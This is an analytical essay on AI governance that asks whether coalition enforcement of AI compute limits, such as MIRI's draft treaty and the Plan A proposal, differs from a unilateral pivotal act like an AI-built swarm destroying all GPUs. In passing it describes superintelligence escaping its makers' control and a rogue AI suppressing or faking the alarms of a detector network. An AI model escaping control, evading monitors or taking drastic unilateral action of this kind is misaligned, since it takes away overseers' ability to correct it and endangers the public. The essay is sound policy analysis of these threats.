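# Does coalition enforcement of AI limits differ from a unilateral pivotal act?

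## Pivotal acts and the coalitions proposed to enforce AI limits

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies explicitly aim to build it, and many researchers fear that the first such system would escape its makers' control and cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI could outperform humans at every task.

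If the danger of catastrophic AI is real, one developer's caution does not remove it, because a less careful developer can carry on unless someone stops them. One proposal is a pivotal act, a single decisive step that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI, usually imagined as taken by one developer using a powerful AI. Another is coalition enforcement, in which several states agree on rules and act together to stop AI development beyond a set limit, by force if necessary.

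Many people who reject a unilateral pivotal act favor enforcement by a coalition, but it is unclear whether the two differ in kind. A coalition that bombs a data center in a country that never signed its agreement also stops someone without their consent, so it is fair to ask what difference the additional signatories make. It is also uncertain whether such a coalition could last long without the support of a dominant state or a world authority.

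Pivotal acts and coalition enforcement both tend to target AI chips. Developers train a modern AI system by using thousands of these specialized chips to adjust billions of numerical settings until the system performs well. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many simple calculations at once. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The chips are expensive and use a lot of power, and very few companies can make them, so an outsider can find, count and destroy them. Algorithms and expertise are much harder to get hold of.

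### What counts as a pivotal act

In 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" in *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. By late 2021, researchers mostly used "pivotal act" for good events that upset the gameboard, either by securing a win or by drastically raising the chance of one. In debates about AI policy, the term usually refers more narrowly to a decisive action that removes the danger of someone building catastrophic AI.

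The Arbital entry marks the definition of a pivotal act as "guarded", with a warning not to stretch it. People who find that their favorite project matters less than they had hoped may be tempted to argue that it could still be relevant through some long chain of effects. For instance, a paper on unemployed truck drivers might ease economic tension between countries, which might make an AI arms race less likely. Yudkowsky objects that such a paper would be only one of many influences on the outcome, while a pivotal act has to change the outcome largely by itself. He contrasts the paper with an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to make AI safe, but they would have centuries of working time while everyone else had months or years, and the best strategy afterward would look nothing like the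 best strategy before.

He also illustrates the idea with a card game. Players deal from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. By this standard, an AI treaty that slowed a few laboratories a little would not be a pivotal act, even if it were welcome, but one that stopped everyone might be.

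The definition of a pivotal act is based on the size of the effect and does not specify the number of actors. The entry also uses the term for "events" as well as acts, and the definition does not strictly require an AI. Most of the examples involve a limited AI carrying out one large task, but the list also includes human intelligence enhancement strong enough to produce people well beyond today's smartest, which a biology program might achieve. A "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime" for dangerous technologies is listed as a borderline case. The entry doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a monitoring regime protects people only as long as it keeps working. Its collective character does not disqualify it, so coalition enforcement can't be excluded from the concept just because several governments are involved.

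People picture a pivotal act as the work of a lone actor mainly because of the usual example, the destruction of all GPUs. In this example, a developer builds an AI powerful enough to design microscopic machines and instructs it to release machines that spread around the world and destroy every GPU they reach. Nobody can then train a new frontier system or run most of the existing ones, which harms every hospital, firm and household that relied on them, as well as the developers who posed the danger.

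How long this would delay frontier AI depends on what else the machines destroy. If the chip factories survive, they can start replacing the stock at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both the chips and their supply chain went out of service, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for frontier AI. That would still be a delay, and people who use the term "pivotal act" disagree about whether delays count. A 2022 LessWrong forum post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, criticizes the use of the term for anything that holds up advanced AI for a few years or decades. One reply suggests a more useful test, under which a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan that uses the time to achieve safety, or if it can last as long as safety takes. The Arbital entry fits this reading, since it accepts a temporary block on hostile superintelligences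 as the "nice case".

Another commenter under the same post argued that the term does harm and should be dropped, because it pushes people toward heroic interventions when most of the safety of a complex system comes from layers of ordinary protection. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting the operators and stopping the reactor, but nobody designs a nuclear plant to rely on that. A defender of the term replied that advanced AI destroys the world by default, and that reaching a good future requires some large, deliberate intervention. The two disagree about whether many modest safeguards can add up to enough protection. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, sides with those who think they can. He proposes what he calls a pivotal process, a change as large as a pivotal act that many institutions bring about by each doing part of it. Coalition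 enforcement falls between the two positions. It uses layers such as chip registers, inspectors and sanctions, but its last layer is a strike, a drastic intervention much like storming the control room.

### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from treating the GPU example as the whole concept. The example combines four separate features: one developer decides, the means are covert and destroy property, nobody else has agreed, and the effect is to stop AI development everywhere.

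These answers can vary independently. If 190 governments voted unanimously to release the same machines, that would change who decides and who has agreed, but not the means or the effect. A single company that switched off its own chips out of conscience would be acting unilaterally, but it would hardly reduce the danger because its rivals would continue. An act is unilateral if one actor decides and acts without the agreement of others, whatever the size of the result. Critics of pivotal acts therefore need to specify which answer they object to. Objecting to violence is not automatically a reason to prefer a coalition, which may use violence too, and anyone who objects to the lack of consent has to ask whose consent the coalition actually obtained.

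Enforcement could also rest on a hegemon or a singleton. A hegemon is a state strong enough to make and enforce rules for others largely alone. A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Bostrom has argued that some global problems may need a singleton to solve them. Two great powers that police everyone else by mutual agreement are neither a hegemon nor a singleton, as long as each remains free to disagree with the other.

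### The MIRI draft agreement

No binding international agreement capped AI development as of May 2026, when MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal still treated adoption as a future step. The United Nations has a new annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) offers a roadmap for it. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not limit training runs.

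The most detailed proposal for a limit on AI is the draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. In it, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they expect the next contender to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a halt would be only a short postponement unless it also covered those unwilling to join, and most of the treaty's harsher clauses follow from that.

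An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, runs the arrangement. It sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections, and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips and propose changes to the technical limits. Council decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body. The council may admit new members and may invite other states that have joined the agreement to take part in its debates. These states can each send a representative to the division that classifies restricted research, but they have no vote on policy. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects where AI power lies and that having fewer decision-makers makes the agreement quicker to adjust.

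The draft limits training in three tiers. Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train a system without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer has to report the run in advance and give access to its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China have to approve it in writing. Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is prohibited, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A separate cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed.

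These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because algorithms keep improving. They rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, a restriction that Scher and colleagues say they regret but consider necessary.

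Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could prove that a half-finished system meets this definition. But the article also has parties assume that any unauthorized development in breach of the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. An enforcer could therefore rely on evidence of an oversized training run without having to show what the developer intended.

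Each party would gather its AI chips into declared facilities so that compliance with the limits can be checked. This would apply to every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing AI models under monitoring. The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup>. A data center with 100,000 H100s would pass the prohibited level in under three hours.

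Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power draw. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Article V of the draft gives parties 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but under the timetable in the appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take two years.

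Consolidation also makes it easier to use force. Chips in a few known buildings are easier to watch and, as Scher and colleagues note, easier to disable if a party keeps breaking the agreement. Verification methods may include switches that let the Executive Council turn chips off remotely when it cannot confirm what they are doing. A state that joins therefore makes its own hardware more vulnerable to the coalition.

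A state that stays out faces a different sort of pressure. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. Sales of these chips, and of the machines that make them, to non-parties are denied by default. Parties also need the technical body's authorization to sell non-parties other advanced chips, meaning anything made at the 28-nanometer scale or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent monitored computing power located in party states, though the coalition could cut this off as well. The proposal presents members' access as an incentive to join and predicts that pressure from the two leading powers would bring in nearly every state. That seems plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but less so for a country that has its own chip industry or has already stockpiled or smuggled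 what it needs.

Suppose a non-party has gathered 20,000 smuggled H100s and begins a run above the limit. Under Article XII, parties should normally start with trade restrictions or other economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a party may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber operations to sabotage the project, interdiction or seizure of the chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy the hardware. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, though the article does not rank these measures. The acting state has to limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. As soon as security permits, it publishes a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

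More procedure applies to a party suspected of cheating. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can call an inspection, with access due within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

The sequence from sanctions to strikes has an exception for emergencies and time-sensitive situations, and the exception may be large. Sanctions usually need months or years to work. By the draft's figures, 20,000 H100s would pass the prohibited level in about fourteen hours. Building superintelligence would presumably take far more computation, and nobody knows how much more. But a government that feared superintelligence was close could readily argue for skipping the early steps, based on intelligence that outsiders could not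 easily check.

The draft agreement lets a single party undertake Protective Actions on "credible evidence", against parties and non-parties alike. The Executive Council may recommend action beforehand, but its approval is not required. Afterward, it reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The council works by consensus, and Article III does not require members to recuse themselves from their own cases, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

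The draft is closer to the GPU example in who decides than the word "coalition" suggests, because states agree on the rule together but one of them may decide alone to strike. Unlike a developer acting in secret, that state has other members' advance promises to help, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures against non-parties, and not to retaliate for measured Protective Actions. A non-party that is targeted has made no such promises, and a state that withdraws from the agreement remains a possible target.

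### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, and members of the group present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

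The MIRI team would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as it takes, possibly decades. Under Plan A, the United States and China would instead agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together, while existing companies continued to train and sell AI beneath it. In the mid-2030s the two governments would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, use them to work on safety, and reach superintelligence around 2040. A defector under the MIRI draft is therefore anyone who trains past a low fixed limit, while a defector under Plan A is anyone who exceeds the ceiling in force at the time.

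The controls on chips have three parts. First, the two governments jointly control new supply. Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments instruct all of them to ship only to licensed customers, and each government sends auditors to check. Second, they locate existing chips. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant can produce, and sales records help to trace the rest. Third, they move the chips into licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where each side can inspect what the other is running. The monitoring equipment is not finished yet, and Alexander reports an estimate that this will take one to two years.

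The project's planners estimate that this process would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, but nobody has carried out such a search, so the figure should not be treated as a measurement. It is consistent with Scher and colleagues' account of detection, because most chips are in large facilities, which are hard to hide.

The missing 1.5 percent is harder to judge. Alexander assumes that each side hides as much as it can and devotes it to the most dangerous military AI it can build. He reports a calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because a secret program with a small share of the world's computing power falls far behind the open ones. Scher and colleagues think the risk depends instead on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. For a country with ten million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent is 150,000, more than enough to break the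 MIRI limit in an afternoon. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Each team's way of counting makes sense given what it fears. If the main danger is a rival pulling ahead, a small hidden stock of chips is tolerable as long as the open projects keep advancing. But a team worried about anyone building superintelligence has to consider that a small stock could eventually be enough to do it, especially as algorithms improve. This helps explain why the MIRI draft covers clusters as small as 17 chips and restricts research, while Plan A accepts some leakage and has a deadline.

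Plan A also places lighter controls on ordinary hardware. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander stresses that the controls apply mainly to high-end AI chips, such as the H100 at around $40,000 each, and not to phones or laptops. The plan calls for open research, while the MIRI draft calls for restrictions. One commenter on the announcement objected that publishing everything would help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest machines, which would make control over big data centers of little use. A Plan A co-author replied that limiting what researchers may say to each other would damage public understanding of the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will and someone found a way to reduce the drawbacks.

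Alexander gives other countries a small role as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules, and in return they get data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI on its own. Under the supply controls, a country that declined would have no license and so would get no new chips. The MIRI draft treats a refusing state as a potential threat that needs watching and, in the extreme case, bombing, while Alexander mostly treats it as too weak to matter. His assumption holds only while frontier AI needs vast amounts of hardware from a handful of factories, and he expects the hardware requirement to fall over the following decades.

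The plan is vague about how the rules get made. A critique on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban that binds both sides. Under the scenario's general principle, practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" judge unsafe become illegal everywhere. The critic objects that this only describes how power already works. Agreements are useful because they limit what raw strength can settle, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do.

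The critic also suggests that the gap may be hard to fill because, if the United States and China deadlock, other countries would have to cast the tie-breaking vote, and neither power is likely to accept that. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem, since a proposal without consensus in the council fails and the existing limits stay in place. That default suits an agreement meant to keep limits fixed better than it suits Plan A, where the ceiling has to keep moving. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even a loose arrangement with full transparency would improve on the present race.

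Some third countries would have a riskier role than observer. The plan would place Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each power could destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal collapsed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), objects that this treats the hosts as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". The objection seems right about how little say the hosts would have. Canada and Mongolia could presumably refuse the data centers, but once they had accepted them, Washington or Beijing would decide whether to destroy buildings on the hosts' soil.

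## The view that coalition enforcement is a pivotal act by committee

Canada and Mongolia would at least have agreed to host the data centers. Under the MIRI draft, a state that agreed to nothing could still have its hardware destroyed, which makes a coalition look a lot like a pivotal act carried out by a committee. Various people have made parts of this case, mostly in forum debates. Put together, it runs as follows:

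1. What makes something a pivotal act is its effect, not how many people carry it out.
2. A ban on superintelligence that held everywhere would have the same effect.
3. Some developers and governments will not want to stop, so a ban has to coerce them, as a pivotal act does.
4. An enforced ban and a pivotal act therefore differ only in the number of hands.

People can use this argument for opposite purposes. One is to press supporters of a coalition to admit how much force they are proposing. The other is to defend pivotal acts, on the grounds that anyone who would accept the force from a group of governments does not object to force as such.

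### The 2022 exchange about an "AI immune system"

In June 2022, Critch tried to separate the size of a change from the number of people who make it. His post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of emitters would also stand ready to fire electromagnetic pulses, which knock out electronics, at any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in various jurisdictions. He admits that the scheme lacks detail and asks readers to assume it would work, because he is interested in how it comes about.

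Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that stopping everyone from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, and that anything with that much power is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky concluded that a developer would need a very capable AI to do something like burning all GPUs. Critch concludes that nobody should try to do it alone. He thinks that dividing the work among many parties would let the change happen piece by piece and would alarm rival laboratories and armed forces less, though he does not predict that the parties would manage to coordinate.

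Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether it required superhuman AIs to rewrite the world's software. He asked how "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters" would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how scary such measures are. A vague proposal sounds gentler, but nobody can tell whether it is without the details.

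The questions are loaded, since Critch had not proposed a dictatorship, but the one about countries that refuse is hard to avoid. An emitter can operate in a country only if the government allows it or someone else puts the emitter within range, and Critch's sketch does not cover a government that refuses.

Other commenters reached the same problem through engineering questions. One doubted that anyone could build such an emitter without an explosive charge, and so saw the scheme as a system that fires missiles at computers, which made the rate of false alarms matter a great deal. This commenter also asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia, which might not be "on board with this plan". Another commenter thought the detector could be hacked. Engineers can make a simple machine with fixed software very hard to break into,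 but a detector of rogue AI would have to process messy information and accept regular updates. A rogue AI might suppress the alarm or fake the signal that the emitters had fired. The updates also raise a political problem, because whoever writes them decides in practice what counts as rogue, however many countries own the emitters.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to ruling out pivotal acts. He worried that talk of processes would encourage plans with so many steps and participants that it would be hard to see which part saves the world, and therefore harder to spot flaws. Each added step could fail, and a committee could slow down a good project until it was too late. Bensinger considered delay a serious danger because he expected that once any group worked out how to build a generally capable AI, some system would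 destroy the world within a few years unless someone prevented it.

He compared this to the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked testing. That reduced the harm that tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, an AI project that renounces drastic action may do less damage itself but leave the world in more danger.

Bensinger thought a pivotal act could be less destructive than burning GPUs. He preferred the idea of using AI to make fast-running digital copies of the best human thinkers. Thousands of copies could then monitor AI projects around the world and intervene only when a project became dangerous. This combination of monitoring and selective intervention is much closer to coalition enforcement than burning GPUs is, and the main remaining difference is whom the monitors answer to.

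Another commenter replied that looking for pivotal acts makes people overlook small shifts that could add up, such as getting a fifth of AI developers each year to start taking safety seriously. Bensinger estimated that if the future is saved, there is a 2 to 5 percent chance that pivotal processes will be how. The commenter put about the same odds on pivotal acts being the solution. These are only guesses, but they suggest that the two disagreed less about the use of force than about whether gradual change can work at all.

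### Whether a ban would have the same effect

Arbital's definition supports the claim that what matters is an act's effects. In its card game, a joker that permanently prevented anyone from drawing an ace would be "astronomically significant" whoever played it, even if it was not good. Critch, however, uses "pivotal act" for something done by a single agent-like entity, so a joint effort cannot be one. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the term means, and neither usage settles whether the objections to a lone developer also apply to a coalition. Still, Critch's own example gives the committee view considerable support, because the emitters and the outcome are the same in both versions.

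A ban that held everywhere would remove the same danger as burning all GPUs. Unlike burning them, the MIRI draft would let existing uses of AI continue. A ban would also have to stay effective every day, while the GPUs would only have to be burned once.

A ban would probably also arrive gradually. In the path MIRI describes, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together. Binding limits come later, and other countries join after that. No single step is clearly the pivotal act. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* made the general point that the term creates an artificial break in a continuous range of actions, and that events can change course without anything looking decisive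 at the time. Gradual adoption weakens the comparison with a single act, but it does little to answer the claim about effects, because a series of small steps can have the same effects.

### The argument from superhuman tools

A ban has the effect of a pivotal act only if it holds, and some people doubt that a coalition could enforce it by ordinary means. The argument comes from an exchange under *my current theory of change to mitigate existential risk* (2023), a forum post by the pseudonymous mesaoptimizer. According to the post, trying to delay superintelligence through unilateral pivotal acts would destroy trust and speed up the race, while government-backed limits might delay it by a decade or two.

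A commenter objected that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and that a conventional moratorium would also be one if it helped. The commenter thought a moratorium enforced with today's tools would probably not last until researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe. Limited AI systems could help by improving cybersecurity and control over chips.

Mesaoptimizer replied that "pivotal act" in the post meant using extremely powerful enforcement tools that would make a real difference to when superintelligence arrives. Mesaoptimizer found it hard to imagine a consensus for using superhuman tools even within one US agency, let alone between the United States and the European Union, and expected the act to surprise almost everyone with influence over the world's future. Mesaoptimizer therefore considered any such act unilateral, even if a government launched it.

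Together, the two positions imply that a coalition may not be able to enforce limits for long with ordinary tools, but that using superhuman tools would make it a small group acting on everyone else. The argument is still worth considering, although Mesaoptimizer later disowned the reasoning in the post because of "multiple epistemological errors", while adding that its main claims had not changed radically.

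Whether ordinary tools are enough depends on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. If it needs as much as today's large data centers hold, inspectors and satellites may be enough. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues rely on, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today will take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. A cluster too small for intelligence services to find reliably could then train it in about a week.

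If the draft's research restrictions succeed in slowing that decline, ordinary enforcement could last a long time. If they mostly fail, enforcers will have to search ever smaller premises, and the case for superhuman tools will get stronger each year. The argument therefore casts more doubt on how long a ban can last than on whether one could start.

The claim that superhuman tools would stay unilateral is weaker. It depends on the act being a surprise, but a coalition could announce its tools and agree in advance on when to use them. But states outside the inner circle would still have little control over the tools. MIRI's summary describes the draft's Executive Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, so the circle could remain very small.

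### Whether a ban must coerce the unwilling

The argument also assumes that some states will have to be forced. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, uses game theory to challenge this. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. People often model an arms race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's illustration of the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its restrained rival gets 0.

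Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint then gives it 10*p* on average, while racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these payoffs, states would have reason to comply even if verification were far from perfect, and there would be little need to enforce the agreement.

The same paper gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will race. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones depend on what leaders believe. States also have to agree that the danger is serious before a race becomes a trust dilemma for them.

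Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a similar point in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a reckless government might gamble on superintelligence if it expected a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think the true odds are far worse, and that any government that understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. But they want force to be available against a government that does not understand, and they would accept war if that government chose to escalate.

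So a coalition enforcing a ban may not have to coerce anyone in practice, but it has to be ready to. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". That would spare lives, but a government that stops because it fears an attack has still been coerced, unlike one that stops because it thinks superintelligence would kill its own people.

A pivotal act that destroys GPUs would affect both governments alike, even the one that would have stopped anyway. A coalition uses force only on states that refuse, so each state that joins willingly reduces the number of people who have the decision imposed on them. It is unclear how many would join willingly, though, because the MIRI draft cuts non-parties off from advanced chips.

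An attack on a state that refuses to comply destroys the same buildings and may kill the same technicians whether one country or a coalition carries it out. The precedent that Yudkowsky and Soares cite for treaty enforcement is the limited US strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, which one government ordered. That supports the suspicion that a coalition's last resort looks much the same as unilateral action to the state under attack.

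But rules can help even the target. A government that knows the limit and the consequences of crossing it can avoid a strike by stopping. Nobody could avoid the GPU machines that way. If Anyone Builds It stresses that states should make the threat clear in advance, so that no one provokes a strike by miscalculating. But this protection comes from announcing a rule and sticking to it, which a single dominant state could do and a coalition might not do.

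### What the number of hands changes

A coalition is better than a lone enforcer that follows the same rules only if the additional members themselves contribute something. Bensinger worried that they mostly add points of failure. Whether they do depends on whether a task requires every member to succeed or just one. If five countries each have to shut down their own projects, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of success, all five succeed only about 59 percent of the time. But if two countries independently watch the same site, and each has a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one will catch it 99 percent of the time.

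A global ban has to cover every country with enough chips, though the MIRI draft adds some redundancy by committing the United States and China to separate verification efforts with their own intelligence services. A lone developer who set out to destroy every GPU would also have to succeed in every country, so that difficulty does not come from working with others. The delays that Bensinger feared are more specific to committees. The draft addresses them by letting one party strike without waiting for the council, which makes the action faster but much less collective.

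Bensinger's point about concealment is stronger. A long sequence of registers, inspections and licenses can obscure what happens to a country that ignores all of them. Critch's sketch has this problem, but the MIRI draft largely avoids it by openly naming military strikes and setting conditions for them.

Even if all of this is granted, little follows about who may decide. An arrest and a kidnapping both involve force and can have the same immediate effect on the person taken, but people judge them differently because of who authorized them and what the person can do if there has been a mistake. Because the argument classifies acts by their effects, it leaves these differences out and cannot show that they are unimportant. "Only the number of hands differs" would follow only if authority, rules and remedies were the same for a coalition as for a unilateral actor, and the premises don't establish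 that.

One commenter under Critch's post thought the question of who decides would mostly resolve itself, because a developer with an AI that reliably served good ends would ask it whether to act alone or through others, and the AI would dissuade the developer from a bad choice. Another commenter pointed out that a pivotal process might be complete before anyone had such an AI. The first commenter's argument also assumes much of what is in dispute, since everyone else would have to trust one developer's judgment that its AI was fit to give the advice.

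The comparison with an arrest does not justify coalition enforcement either. Police usually act under laws that also protect the person they detain, and a court separate from the police can order a release. Under the MIRI draft, a state outside the treaty has no vote on the rules, and the council that reviews a strike may consist of only the state that carried it out and one other.

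## The view that lawful, shared enforcement is different in kind

Critch's case for a difference in kind starts with what happens once a developer merely plans to stop everyone else, well before any strike. People who see such a difference mostly don't base it on how well a council would review a strike.

### What the plan does to rivals

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* was a sequel to a post Critch had published earlier in 2022 about how intending to carry out a pivotal act can do harm, even if no one does it. He imagined an institution that plans to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, to shut down every other AGI project by force. It might hack competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run mass media campaigns to get them legally shut down, or demonstrate one of these powers and threaten to use it.

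Such an institution has to hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and Critch expects neighboring institutions to avoid working with them. He also expects that as the team grows, its members will know each other less well, and a new hire who expresses ordinary outside opinions will start to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team obtains a powerful system, members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Meanwhile, employees will leave and tell others about the plan. Rival laboratories will learn that this one is prepared to destroy their property, fear for their safety, and race harder with less care.

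Critch thinks humanity should develop tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country builds AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to do it, and he thinks they reach that plan through a bad inference. They reason that if the first group to build AGI safely allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will eventually cause human extinction, so the first group has to destroy the others' hardware. Critch agrees that AGI is dangerous but would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". A developer could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, well before it has AGI, and the outsiders could help to regulate.

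A commenter under the post doubted this. Governments have seen alarming results from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and the world still hasn't banned it. A ban there should have been easier, since people already understand plagues and much less money is at stake. The commenter thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by orders of magnitude, even allowing for rivals' reactions. Critch answered that this ignored the damage done by intending such an act. The commenter accepted that there was damage, but said Critch had listed the harms of one plan without comparing them to the odds that governments would act at all. That criticism seems fair. In the sequel, Critch concedes that involving more actors makes coordination harder, but gives no estimate of how much.

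An openly announced coalition would probably avoid most of the problems Critch describes among its members. It has no secret to leak, and each member can inspect the others' chips instead of guessing at their plans. Recruitment is also easier, because states already employ inspectors, customs officers and pilots. They work under orders and public rules, and don't need to believe that they are personally entitled to overrule the rest of the world.

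In a post about countries that refuse to join the coalition, MIRI accepts that one of them might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Members that still had their own hardware, and weren't sure they could stop that country, might then abandon the agreement and race as well. Critch describes the same mechanism among laboratories. Individual researchers would also have reason for fear, because MIRI wants those who do banned work to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a country that hasn't joined.

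MIRI answers that states outside the coalition, however frightened, would have too few chips to get much closer to superintelligence. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that state-of-the-art chips require, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country that can't buy new ones should see its stock shrink.

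That reply works better once the controls are in place than while governments are still negotiating them. A country that sees a coalition forming has a reason to stockpile chips and hire researchers while it still can. The reply also depends heavily on who is left out. If the United States and China are both members, the frightened states are mostly ones that could not win a race. But if the United States formed a coalition with its allies and left out China, China would be in the position of Critch's rival laboratory, and would also have a chip industry and nuclear weapons. Announcing the plan openly would not calm Beijing. So the reassurance comes mainly from including everyone near the frontier, and much less from openness alone.

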